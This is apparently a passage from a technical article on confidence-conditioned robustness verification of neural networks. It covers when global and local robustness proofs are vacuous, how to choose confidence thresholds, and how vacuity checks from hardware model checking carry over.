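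Such a proof is also suspicious because Izza and Marques-Silva's argument against unconditional global robustness still applies when almost no inputs are exempt. Unless training produces a strip of exact ties, which is very unlikely, the property fails at a 50% threshold for any ε above zero. If the two networks really are robust at every confidence above 50%, each must give one answer throughout its domain, or at least within each combination of categories.

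The networks' accuracies, 77% on Adult and 94% on the law student data, fit this explanation. Always giving the more common answer would be about as accurate, because in the public datasets about 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less and about 95% of the law students pass the bar exam.

However, "above 50%" may only mean that the proofs begin at the first threshold tested above 50%. If that threshold was 55%, for example, the networks could have a real decision boundary with a narrow strip of low confidence around it. The argument doesn't apply to COMPAS, because a three-class network can have confidence below 50% near a boundary.

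In 2026, Athavale and colleagues verified the Law School network again, at a confidence threshold of 60% and tolerances of 0.001 and 0.1. This time they found a confident input, so the proof isn't vacuous. But one confident input doesn't show that the network makes confident predictions of both passing and failing. If the network always predicts a pass, it is robust for any tolerance, and the proof doesn't show how well it separates students who pass from those who fail.

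### Larger networks

TwoSafe, the tool from the 2026 paper, can verify much larger networks. Like the 2024 method, it follows two inputs, but it also tracks the difference between the two runs from layer to layer. Athavale and colleagues use a toy network to show why this helps. If both runs receive the same input, their outputs are identical. Bounding each output separately and subtracting the bounds would still allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, while tracking the difference gives 0.

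When TwoSafe splits a region, a clean cut would miss pairs with one input on each side, so the pieces overlap slightly.

Besides the tiny Law School network, the experiments cover three larger ones. LHC has 80 hidden neurons and classifies particles at CERN from 16 measurements. ACAS Xu has 300 hidden neurons and advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. HAR has 500 hidden neurons and recognises activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor features. The table shows the main results under a two-hour time limit.

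| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 0.1 | 60% | Safe (1.5 s) | Safe (2 s) |
| LHC | 0.001 | 60% | Timeout | Timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 80% | Timeout | Safe (58 s) |
| LHC | 0.001 | 90% | Safe (0.7 s) | Safe (38 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 60% | Timeout | Safe (6,914 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 70% | Safe (6,742 s) | Safe (6,355 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 99% | Safe (182 s) | Safe (146 s) |
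| HAR | 0.001 | 60% | Safe (1.4 s) | Safe (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Counterexample (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 90% | Timeout | Safe (11 s) |
| HAR | 0.01 | 99% | Safe (2.5 s) | Safe (7 s) |

These tolerances are much smaller than the input ranges. Each HAR input runs from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 is 1/200 of its range, although all 561 inputs may change by that much at once. For LHC, a tolerance of 0.001 is 1/1,000 of the range.

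TwoSafe checks the network's confidence at the centre of each region it processes to see whether the thresholds can be reached. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs this way for every network except ACAS Xu. They report this for each network rather than for each threshold, so it isn't clear whether LHC and HAR have inputs with confidence above 99% as well as above 60%.

For HAR at 60%, the counterexample in the table is stronger evidence. It is a pair of inputs within 0.01 of each other that the network puts in different classes, both with more than 60% confidence. TwoSafe replays its counterexamples, so these inputs exist and the network is confident in at least two classes. The HAR proofs at a tolerance of 0.001 and a threshold of 60% cover the same network and domain, so they aren't vacuous.

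The same counterexample also shows that HAR is not asymmetrically robust at a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 60%, because any pair that violates the symmetric property also violates the asymmetric one. The table leaves this case open because TwoSafe ran out of memory on that query.

A confident input in the domain may not resemble anything the network will encounter. The HAR domain includes every combination of 561 values between −1 and 1, many of which no person's movements would produce. At the centre of the full domain, for example, all 561 values are zero. A confident input of this kind makes a proof non-vacuous, but it doesn't show that the proof covers real sensor readings.

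### Is the aircraft proof vacuous?

Athavale and colleagues keep ACAS Xu in their results despite what they call "epistemic uncertainty", because it is a widely used and sufficiently complex benchmark. The asymmetric proof at 70% confidence implies the one at 99%, so the faster 99% proof adds nothing. Whether the proofs are vacuous depends on whether any input in the domain exceeds 60% or 70% confidence.

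The verified domain is small for a "global" proof. ACAS Xu has five inputs, and MathWorks lists their full ranges, which include distances of up to 60,760 feet and speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. The domain allows every angle but restricts the other three inputs. In ordinary units, it covers intruders at least 56,000 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. By our calculation, this is about 0.02% of the full input space, so the network may never be confident in this domain even if it is often confident outside it.

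The scale of the network's outputs also suggests that confident inputs exist. The network scores five possible advisories, and these scores were never meant to be logits. According to MathWorks, one of the benchmark's standard properties requires the "clear of conflict" score to be at least −1,500. A softmax confidence of 99% requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the top two scores. That gap would be tiny for scores of this size, so confidence would often be close to 100%.

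However, the networks in the competition's repository use a different scale. MathWorks notes that their inputs and outputs need shifting and rescaling. The limit for the same property is about 3.99 in the competition's file, with the sign reversed. One unit on this scale therefore equals about 374 points on the original scale, which gives the following gaps.

| Threshold | Smallest logit gap | Gap on the original scale |
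|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | About 150 points |
| 70% | 0.85 | About 320 points |
| 99% | 4.60 | About 1,720 points |

Athavale and colleagues took the network from the competition and describe the domain in rescaled inputs, so they probably used the rescaled outputs too. If so, one advisory would have to lead all the others by more than 1,700 points to reach 99% confidence. Such a lead seems unlikely given the limit of 1,500, although that limit applies to a single score and doesn't rule it out. Leads of 150 or 320 points are more plausible.

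The failed search for confident inputs gives some evidence about these lower thresholds. For the symmetric proof at 60%, TwoSafe made 168,798 splits. Each split replaces one region with two, so the tool processed about 337,600 regions. The paper's description suggests that it checked the centre of every region, in which case no centre reached the threshold. If the centres had been random points, the search would have missed a confident area covering 1/100,000 of the domain only about 3% of the time.

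The centres aren't random, and many may lie close together, so a small confident area could still exist. But TwoSafe splits the regions where its bounds are too loose to exclude a violation, so it should move towards confident inputs. We therefore suspect that the ACAS Xu proofs are vacuous at all three thresholds, although neither the scale nor the search proves it.

The running times don't help determine whether any confident inputs exist. Athavale and colleagues attribute the faster proofs at high thresholds to the smaller region left to check, but the proofs would also be faster if they were vacuous, as with the MNIST queries.

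### Counting confident inputs by sampling

Finding one confident input shows that a proof isn't vacuous, but not how many inputs the proof covers. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) builds a minimum share of confident inputs into its guarantee. The guarantee limits how often a confident input drawn from the data fails to be robust, but gives up certainty about every input in the domain.

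By the definition of conditional probability, this failure rate is a fraction:

$$\Pr(\text{not robust} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{not robust and confident})}{\Pr(\text{confident})}$$

An input is "confident" if its confidence is at least τ, and "not robust" if an input of another class lies closer than the required tolerance. The method draws a large random sample and measures each input's confidence and its distance to the nearest input of another class. If no sampled input is both confident and not robust, such inputs are probably rare, which gives an upper limit for the numerator of the fraction.

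Blohm and colleagues point out that this limit alone "may lead to vacuous guarantees". If no input reaches the threshold, the numerator is zero for any network. They therefore also use the sample to establish a lower bound on the denominator, and divide the first limit by it. Above a certain threshold, too few sampled inputs are confident to establish that bound, so the method gives no robustness guarantee for confident inputs.

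They ran the method measuring the distance in two ways, with an attack that searches for a nearby input of another class and with the verification library auto_LiRPA. We calculated the last row of the table from their formula.

| | With the attack | With auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the sample | 989,534 | 31,635 |
| Limit on inputs that are confident but not robust | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Minimum share of confident inputs | 1% | 5% |
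| Resulting limit among confident inputs | 1% | 5% |
| Share of the sample that must be confident | 1.3% | 6.8% |

The last row exceeds the required minimum because a sample can overstate the true share by chance. Both guarantees hold with 99% probability if the sample represents the data. An attack can also miss a nearby input of another class, so the figures in the first column hold only for perturbations the attack can find.

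Sampling works for far larger networks than global proofs do. Blohm and colleagues tested 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters, and checked the guarantees on separate test images. In 211 of 230 runs, the guarantee held on the test images at every confidence level. Most of the exceptions came from a few splits of the data. Blohm and colleagues suspect that the samples for those splits, made by adding noise to validation images, did not represent the data perfectly.

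This method would have exposed the vacuous MNIST passes in Afzal and colleagues' experiments. If a network's confidence never rises much above 23%, no sampled image reaches a threshold of 57.5%, and the result is "undefined" rather than "safe".

The disadvantage is that the guarantee covers typical inputs rather than all of them. A 1% failure rate among confident inputs may be acceptable for random noise, but an attacker can choose inputs from that 1%, or inputs unlike anything in the data. A global proof with confident inputs on both sides of a boundary also rules out failures on these inputs.

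Some other sampling guarantees limit only the numerator of the fraction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces a computationally heavy robustness check with a lighter one, which in its simplest form approves every input above a confidence cut-off. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed their class. A check that approves nothing would satisfy this, so the guarantee means little without the share of inputs approved. The paper reports that share as 56.11% in its main ImageNet experiment. If that share stays the same under attack, at most about 8.9% of the approved inputs have a changed class.

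One can also drop the confidence condition and accept some failures instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, generate realistic handwritten characters and estimate how often random perturbations change the class of each one. For about 95% of the characters, at most one perturbation in 100,000 changes the class. If they allow only one in 10^15, the share falls to about 74%. This result can't be vacuous for lack of confident inputs, because it counts every generated character, including ambiguous ones near a decision boundary.

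## How should a confidence threshold be chosen?

Papers on confidence-based robustness give little advice on choosing a threshold. Afzal and colleagues, for instance, describe the threshold τ as a "tunable user specified parameter". Researchers have set thresholds in three main ways, and each gives the proof a different meaning.

| Where to set τ | What a proof then means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
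| Where the deployed system starts to accept answers | Noise cannot turn one accepted answer into another | The system's own threshold may be arbitrary |
| At a level that most correct answers reach | The guarantee covers a known share of ordinary inputs | The level may be too low for any network to pass |
| At the lowest level the verifier can prove | No input above τ changes class under the perturbation | Few inputs, or none, may lie above τ |

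### Matching the deployed system

If a system rejects low-confidence answers or sends them to a person, the obvious choice of τ is the lowest confidence at which it accepts an answer. A symmetric proof at that threshold means the system never accepts different answers for two inputs within ε of each other.

The proof's confidence threshold can be lower than the one at which the system accepts answers, but not higher. If a system accepts answers with at least 80% confidence, a proof at 70% covers all of them, but a proof at 90% doesn't cover those between 80% and 90%.

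The threshold can also be chosen from the robustness proof. In their 2026 dog and cat example, Athavale and colleagues start from a network known to be robust at confidences of 80% or more and conclude that it would be reasonable to reject answers below that level. But the proof then determines how many answers the system rejects, and the operator should know that number before agreeing to the threshold.

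The theory behind such systems is called selective classification. It describes a classifier that may decline to answer by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \Pr(\mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \tau) \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \tau)$$

Raising τ never increases the coverage, and it usually lowers the risk. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user choose an acceptable error rate, then use labelled examples to find a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate below that limit.

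The 1,000 invented images from the calibration example show how this differs from taking the confidence at face value. Suppose every image's confidence is within five percentage points of its group's average.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate implied by confidence | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15% | 25% |
| 70% | 90% | 11.7% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 5% | 10% |

An operator who wants about 10% errors needs a threshold of 90%. One who trusts the confidence values would probably choose a threshold close to 70% and get twice as many errors as expected. Calibration isn't strictly necessary here, because the operator can read the right threshold off the last column once someone has measured those values.

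If the deployed threshold was chosen badly, a proof that uses the same threshold can be correct, but it describes a badly configured system. Suppose an operator chooses 80% because it is a round number. With the MNIST networks, whose published confidences are near 23%, the system would probably reject every digit. With the traffic sign networks, it would accept every unaltered sign in the benchmark, but also the misreading of 80 km/h as 120 km/h.

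A vacuous proof does less harm in a system that rejects inputs below the confidence threshold than it does elsewhere. If no input reaches the threshold, the system rejects everything, and its operators will notice on the first day.

Relaxed robustness and the symmetric property both still allow noise to push an accepted answer below the threshold. For example, a system with an 80% threshold would send the perturbed ship to a human reviewer because the network's confidence drops sharply, even though the predicted class stays the same. One such case is harmless, but an attacker who could do this to every image might overwhelm the reviewers. Strong robustness prevents these drops for the seeds it covers if τ2 equals the system's threshold.

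### Keeping a fixed share of correct answers

A developer without a deployed system can derive a threshold from clean data. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained networks to have low confidence on adversarial examples, so that a threshold could filter them out. They used 1,000 held-out test images to set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images the network classifies correctly. For their network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this gave a threshold of about 60%.

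Stutz and colleagues considered it unacceptable to reject a significant share of correct answers, so they chose a threshold that rejects very few. They also tried rejecting 2% and 5% of correct answers, but this improved robustness only slightly and discarded many more clean images.

Their measure of robustness also takes rejection into account. It is an error rate: the number of test images that an attack can turn into an accepted mistake, divided by the number that have at least one accepted version within the allowed perturbation. For a network that rejected everything, this rate would be undefined (zero divided by zero) rather than a perfect zero. On SVHN, the rate was 39.1% for their network and 56.0% for one with standard adversarial training, each with its own threshold.

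These figures come from attacks, so the true error rates could be higher. The strongest single attack on the SVHN network found an error rate of 23.6%, and it took seven kinds of attack with many restarts to reach 39.1%. A verifier would not underestimate the error rate, and it could use the same threshold.

A threshold that keeps 99% of a network's correct answers can keep a smaller share of all inputs. That share is at least 99% of the network's accuracy. The SVHN network is 97.1% accurate, so it keeps at least about 96% of all images, but a network with 71% accuracy might keep only 70%.

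The estimate also needs enough images. The threshold rejects nine of about 970 correct answers, so by our calculation the true share of correct answers it rejects is likely between 0.5% and 1.8%. The 15 MNIST images in the competition benchmark would be far too few, since 1% of 15 is less than one image.

This method guarantees coverage, but it can produce a threshold that is too low to be useful. Suppose 99% of a ten-class network's correct answers have a confidence of at least 30%. At the boundary between two classes, confidence can be as high as 50%. If it exceeds 30% anywhere along a boundary in the domain, both global properties fail for any tolerance above zero. The verdict would be "unsafe", which would not show whether the network is robust on its more confident answers. The developer could raise the threshold to keep 90% or 50% of correct answers instead, but the guarantee would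 then cover fewer of them.

### Letting the verifier find the threshold

The binary search that Athavale and colleagues used in 2024 returns the lowest threshold at which a network is globally robust. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes the same kind of threshold directly. It measures confidence by the gap between the two highest scores, without softmax, and looks for the smallest gap δ such that a given perturbation never changes the class of an input with a gap of at least δ. The perturbation can be noise, a rotation, a shift, a brightness change or a black square.

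Their tool, VHAGaR, bounds δ from below and above. Each input it finds whose class the perturbation can change gives a lower bound, because δ must be larger than that input's gap. An optimisation solver proves upper bounds. If time runs out, the true value lies between the two bounds.

In one experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen examined how confidently a network could classify an image as a 2 and still classify it as a 3 when a black square of three by three pixels covered the centre. Their verifier, VHAGaR, found the exact limit within three hours. Across all their experiments, VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds on the limit were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

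The tool can also compute a separate limit for each pair of classes. A designer might tolerate a network that mistakes a dog for a cat, but not one that mistakes a dog for a truck.

A search like this returns the network's highest confidence on any fragile input, meaning one whose class the perturbation can change. This guarantees that fragile inputs exist just below the threshold, but not that any inputs exist above it. If none do, the proof is vacuous. This happens exactly when the inputs with the highest confidence are fragile.

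Such a search always succeeds, so its result is a measurement and does not show that the network passed a test. If two networks both have a lowest threshold of 80%, but the first network's confidence exceeds it on 92% of test inputs and the second's on 4%, only the first has a useful guarantee.

The threshold alone is also a poor way to compare networks, because it depends on the temperature. The table below shows this for the one-dimensional network with logits x and 0, on the domain from −2 to 2, with a tolerance of 1.5. The figures are our own and refer to the asymmetric property.

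| Temperature | Lowest threshold | The same limit as a logit gap | Share of the domain above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 3.00 | 25% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 0.75 | 25% |

Someone who compared only the thresholds would prefer the network with a temperature of 2, although all three networks give the same answer to every input. Coverage is the same for all three, as it should be. In practice, one would measure coverage on test inputs, since a share of the domain may consist mostly of inputs that never occur.

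Unrealistic inputs can also raise the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search over every possible image, including meaningless noise. If the network classifies one noise image with a large gap and the perturbation changes its class, the lowest threshold rises for real photographs too. They would prefer to exclude such images, but that requires a formal description of which images are meaningful, which they note generally doesn't exist.

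*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) lets the user set a threshold for how typical an input must be for the proof to cover it. It uses a second network, called a flow, which is trained to turn simple random numbers into realistic data and can also be run backwards. The most typical data, up to any share the user chooses, correspond to a simple region of the random numbers, which a verifier can describe with linear constraints. A proof for the most typical 90% therefore covers 90% of the data, to the extent that the flow models the data correctly.

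The property in the main example requires a digit classifier to be confident whenever it classifies an image as a 0 or a 9. An ordinary verifier found counterexamples that were pure noise, but with the flow it found counterexamples from within the modelled data.

This property requires high confidence instead of using it as a condition. A higher threshold makes the property harder to satisfy, and a network with low confidence fails. The property is vacuous only if the network never predicts 0 or 9 in the region.

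### Why not average over several networks?

The τ1 of 57.5% in the strong robustness experiment was an average over all seeds, including some near 23% and others at 100%. An average of two such groups falls between them, so it exempts every seed in the lower group and covers every seed in the higher one. It doesn't reflect what counts as a confident answer for either network.

Choosing a separate threshold for each network avoids this. Suppose three networks correctly classify ten held-out images with the following confidences. The numbers are invented but resemble the published ones.

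| Network | Confidence on ten images (%) |
|---|---|
| Digits | 20.9, 21.8, 22.4, 22.7, 22.9, 23.0, 23.2, 23.3, 23.5, 23.6 |
| Photographs | 38, 47, 52, 58, 61, 66, 72, 80, 88, 96 |
| Traffic signs | 100 for all ten |

The average of all 30 values is 62.8%. To keep 90% of each network's correct answers instead, we set the threshold at the second-lowest of its ten values.

| Network | Covered at the pooled average | Threshold for this network | Covered at this threshold |
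|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 of 10 | 21.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Photographs | 5 of 10 | 47% | 9 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |

Without the traffic signs, the pooled average falls to 44.3% and covers nine photographs instead of five, while the separate thresholds stay the same.

However, a separate threshold can be too lenient for an overconfident network. Relaxed robustness with a threshold close to 100% would exempt the right-of-way sign that a network misread with 98.19% confidence, but a system that accepts answers with at least 80% confidence would act on that mistake. The verified threshold should therefore never be higher than the one the deployed system uses, even if the network's confidences would justify it.

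Limits on the change in confidence have a similar problem. Afzal and colleagues also tested a property called smoothness, which requires the confidence in the seed's class to stay within 10, 25 or 40 percentage points of its original value. A limit of 25 points restricts a ship that starts at 96.17%, but the handwritten 4 starts at 23.56% and cannot lose 25 points. The property therefore allows the 4's confidence to fall to almost zero and its class to change. Only a rise of more than 25 points could violate it.

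### Thresholds on the logit gap

Both global properties are vacuous at the 100% threshold for the traffic signs, because no input's confidence can exceed 100%. The actual confidences are slightly below 100%, but rounding hides the differences. With ten classes, gaps of 10 and 20 both give a confidence of 100.0% to one decimal place.

Setting the threshold on the logit gap avoids the rounding. It also suits the tools, several of which already test the gap instead of the confidence. If the property is defined by the gap, this test is exact, without the error that the number of classes otherwise introduces.

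But a fixed gap is no easier to compare across networks than a fixed confidence. A threshold of 2 would probably exempt all the MNIST seeds, whose gaps seem to be around 1. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 would raise those gaps to about 10, above the threshold, without changing any answer. The limits that VHAGaR computes have the same weakness because they are in the units of each network's scores.

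A quantile of the gap, such as the level that 90% of a network's correct answers reach, does carry over. Changing the temperature divides every gap by the same number, so the same inputs stay above the quantile. The results for relaxed robustness and both global properties are then the same at every temperature. A quantile of the softmax confidence has this advantage only with two classes, because with more classes the temperature can change how the inputs rank by confidence.

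An operator who works with softmax values can still use a gap threshold. Confidence of 80% requires a gap of at least 1.39, so a proof that covers every gap of 1.39 or more is sufficient for a system that accepts answers with at least 80% confidence. A proof that starts at a lower gap is also sufficient.

### A threshold of 0.0046%

At the other extreme, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) uses a threshold τ of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.0046%. The paper studies a safety filter that decides whether an image and a text are unsafe in combination. The method, randomized smoothing, runs the filter on many noisy copies of an input. The smoothed filter flags the input if the share of "unsafe" answers exceeds τ. A certificate proves that this share stays above τ for every perturbation up to a certain size, called the radius.

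The threshold here applies to a share of votes and not to a softmax value, but it has just as much influence on the result. If an attacker changes only the image, the radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of "unsafe" answers on the original input and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. We calculated the radius for σ = 1 at the usual threshold of 50% and at the one in the paper.

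| Share of "unsafe" answers | Radius at τ = 50% | Radius at τ = 0.0046% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 5.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.91 |
| 10% | No certificate | 2.63 |
| 1% | No certificate | 1.58 |

The low threshold adds 3.91 to every radius. Delattre and colleagues report an average radius of 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. If they used σ = 1, almost all of that average comes from the threshold.

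They give three reasons for their choice. They took the value from Chen et al. (2025), who certified text-only defences. They argue that the results are qualitatively stable, because a higher threshold can only shrink the radius. Finally, they consider a low threshold conservative for a safety filter, since an attack succeeds only if it pushes the share of "unsafe" answers below 0.0046%.

The stability argument is weak because it establishes only the direction of the effect, not its size, which the table shows is considerable. The safety argument is better, because missing an unsafe input may well be worse than flagging a harmless one. But the same rule makes the filter extremely easy to trigger. We calculate that, with 10,000 noisy copies and the paper's statistical settings, four "unsafe" answers are enough to certify that an unperturbed input belongs above the threshold.

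A filter that flags every input would receive a perfect certificate, since the certificates cover only "unsafe" decisions. A low threshold therefore makes the property easier to satisfy, and the missing number is how many harmless inputs the filter flags at the same threshold. Confidence conditions have a similar problem, except that a high threshold makes the property easier to satisfy and the missing number is the coverage.

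### Choosing before running the verifier

Raising τ can only make relaxed and global properties easier to satisfy, so anyone who tries increasingly high thresholds will eventually have a success to publish. For example, the activity recognition network HAR violates the symmetric property at 60% but satisfies it at 90% with the same tolerance. Athavale and colleagues published both results. If they had published only the result at 90%, readers would not have known that the network failed at a lower threshold.

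Reporting the coverage doesn't fully solve this, because a developer can still choose a reasonable-looking threshold in order to exclude known failures. Suppose a developer tests strong robustness on five seeds with confidences of 62%, 70%, 78%, 85% and 93%, and the first two are not robust. With τ1 at 60%, three of the five seeds pass. Raising τ1 to 71% excludes the two failures, so the developer can truthfully report a coverage of 60% and a perfect result on the covered seeds.

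The choice of threshold can depend on the network's confidence on clean data, but it should not depend on the verification verdicts. Stutz and colleagues, for example, set their threshold using correctly classified clean images and no adversarial examples. Using held-out images instead of the seeds also prevents the developer from adjusting the threshold to particular seeds. Computing the confidences takes one run of the network per image, which is very little compute compared with verification. In the MNIST experiment, checking them would have shown in advance that a τ1 of 57.5% exempts every seed.

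A developer who wants to test several thresholds can fix the list beforehand and publish every verdict, including the timeouts. If the verdicts have already influenced the choice of threshold, the developer can test a local property again on new seeds. A global property covers the whole domain and leaves no new seeds to draw, so the developer can only publish the results for all the thresholds tried.

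## How can vacuous passes be detected and reported?

Engineers who verify computer chips encountered vacuous passes decades before anyone added confidence conditions to neural network verification. After each successful proof, they run a second query to check whether the property passed only vacuously. This also works for robustness properties, and most of the extra queries take little computation.

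### What chip designers do

A chip specification might say that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. A program called a model checker tests whether every possible run of the design satisfies this specification. A design that never sends a request passes, even if it would fail to acknowledge one.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported that, in their experience at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of whatever the design is connected to).

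A vacuous robustness proof doesn't always point to a problem in the network, since low confidence can be correct on a hard task.

To detect a vacuous pass, Beer and colleagues replace part of the specification with something impossible. For example, "every request leads to an acknowledgement" becomes "every request leads to something impossible", which is true only if there are no requests. If the new specification also passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request. Since the original specification passed, that run must also contain the acknowledgement. Beer and colleagues call this run an interesting witness because it shows a case where the specification holds non-vacuously.

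Kupferman and Vardi generalised the method in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). They test each part of a specification by replacing it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the specification harder to satisfy. If the modified specification still holds, that part did not affect the result.

For common kinds of specification, vacuity checks add very little running time. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend running one after every model-checking run, and consider it essential when the tool returns neither a witness nor a counterexample. A robustness verifier that returns "safe" usually provides neither.

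Some commercial tools have a built-in check for vacuous passes. According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the company's verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) can end each rule with an extra statement that always fails. If the rule still passes, no input reached that statement.

### Testing a robustness property part by part

We can replace each of the three parts of relaxed robustness in the same way: the input is within ε of the seed, its confidence is at least τ, and its class is the same as the seed's. Each replacement gives a stronger query. The application to robustness is our own.

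| Change to the property | Stronger query | Meaning if it is also safe |
|---|---|---|
| Make "same class" impossible | No input within ε reaches τ | The pass is vacuous |
| Drop the confidence condition | Standard robustness | No neighbour changes class at any confidence |
| Drop the distance condition | No input in the domain has another class with confidence τ or more | The tolerance makes no difference |

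A relaxed pass is most informative about the chosen τ and ε when all three stronger queries fail. In that case, the network classifies some inputs near the seed with high confidence, misclassifies others nearby with low confidence, and confidently assigns some inputs further away to other classes.

The second row shows that an unnecessary condition can be good news. If standard robustness holds, the network didn't need the exemption for low-confidence mistakes. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* lists a comparable test for unnecessary requirements. Ben-David and Kupferman point out in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users in hardware verification also find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

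The third row is useful for global properties. If symmetric robustness still holds without the distance condition, all confident inputs in the domain share one class, as with the medical classifier that is confident only when it predicts "healthy". Its proof covers some confident inputs, so a search for a single witness would not reveal the problem.

### Checks for local properties

For strong robustness, one run of the network on the seed is enough.

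For relaxed robustness, that run is conclusive only if the seed reaches τ. Otherwise, an attack program can search for a neighbour that does, by repeatedly adjusting the input to raise the confidence while staying within ε. If the attack fails, the verifier can try to prove that no neighbour reaches τ, which would show that the pass is vacuous.

It's worth running the standard query as well, to see whether a relaxed pass relied on the exemption for low-confidence mistakes. The 18 ImageNet queries of Afzal and colleagues show the difference:

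| Verdict | Standard robustness | Relaxed, τ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 7 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 |
| Timeout | 11 | 11 |

Six of the seven relaxed passes therefore had no misclassification to exempt. The seventh is for the carpenter's kit that the network can mistake for an abacus. Each query covers only one wrong class, so even the six standard proofs don't rule out every misclassification.

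Checking the verifier's own condition on the seed can also reveal cases that fail automatically. Afzal and colleagues report that almost 99% of the MNIST queries violated smoothness, which limits how much the confidence in the seed's class may change. They conclude that the networks are "highly unsmooth".

By our calculation, the softmax approximation may be responsible. The handwritten 4 starts at 23.56% confidence, so with a limit of 25 points it must stay below 48.56%. The verifier can't check this directly, and its approximation can only confirm that a class's confidence is below 50% if some other class has a larger logit. The unaltered 4 fails this test because the network classifies it correctly.

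The same happens with a limit of 10 points. With a limit of 40, the approximation requires a logit gap below 0.56, and the seed's gap is probably about 1. The clean image is therefore already a counterexample at the two lower limits, and probably at 40.

### Finding confident inputs for a global property

A global proof needs witnesses in more than one class. There are three ways to search for them, and it makes sense to try them in order of increasing computation.

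The check that takes the least computation is to run the network on test inputs from the verified domain and count how many it assigns to each class with confidence above τ. If a class has none, an attack program can search for one by starting from test inputs or random points and pushing the confidence in that class as high as possible. If the search also fails, a verifier can try to prove that no such input exists in the domain.

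This last query involves only one input, whereas global robustness compares two, so the query should be considerably easier than the proof it accompanies. The search for confident inputs found none for ACAS Xu, and five such queries, one per advisory, could settle whether the proofs for that system are vacuous.

The softmax approximation requires some care. With five classes and a confidence threshold of 60%, an input needs a logit gap above 0.41 to exceed the threshold, and a gap above 1.79 guarantees that it does.

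| Result of the search | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The verifier proves that no gap exceeds 0.41 | The global proof is vacuous |
| An input has a gap above 1.79 | The input is a witness |
| The largest gap found is between 0.41 and 1.79 | The exact softmax decides whether this input is a witness |

If the input in the last row has a confidence of 60% or less, the search has to continue, because another input with a similar gap may still exceed the threshold.

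One witness doesn't show that confident inputs are common or realistic. Certora similarly warns that its own check is "not a good measure for coverage". A witness from the test data is better evidence, and the share of test inputs above τ in each class is better still.

If the network's confidence doesn't exceed τ on any of 1,000 representative test inputs, we can be 95% sure that it exceeds τ on fewer than 0.3% of such inputs. But the domain may contain unusual inputs on which it does, so only a verifier can prove that the pass is vacuous.

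### Could the verifier check this automatically?

Certora's tool can automatically add its vacuity check to any rule. This is harder for confidence-based robustness because of how the queries are written.

Afzal and colleagues describe vnnlib, the file format that the verification competition uses. A file contains the condition P on the input and the negation of the condition Q on the output. Automatically checking whether any input satisfies P would not detect vacuous passes for relaxed robustness. The confidence condition concerns the output, so it belongs to Q. P requires only that the input be within ε of the seed, and the seed itself always satisfies that.

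For strong robustness, the file need not include the seed's confidence. Afzal and colleagues compute it beforehand, so the verifier only has to check the requirement on the neighbours. A tool that receives such a file cannot detect that a threshold τ1 exists.

The person who writes the query must therefore also write the vacuity check. In Afzal and colleagues' encoding of relaxed robustness, Q holds if no class leads all the others by the required gap or if the seed's class has the largest logit. Deleting the second condition turns the query into a vacuity check. The verifier then determines whether every neighbour lacks a class with the required lead. If it returns "safe", no neighbour reaches τ and the original pass is vacuous. If it returns a counterexample, running that input through the network shows whether its confidence actually reaches τ.

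This query would also show how many of the 90 MNIST cases pass relaxed robustness vacuously, which the published results leave open.

### Scores that give nothing for abstaining

Researchers who build classifiers that may decline to answer have a similar problem, because a classifier that always declines never changes its answer.

The networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) output an extra label, ⊥, when the gap between the top two logits is too small to guarantee the class. Two nearby inputs must share a class unless the network outputs ⊥ on at least one of them. This condition has the same structure as symmetric global robustness, with ⊥ in place of low confidence, and a network that always outputs ⊥ satisfies it.

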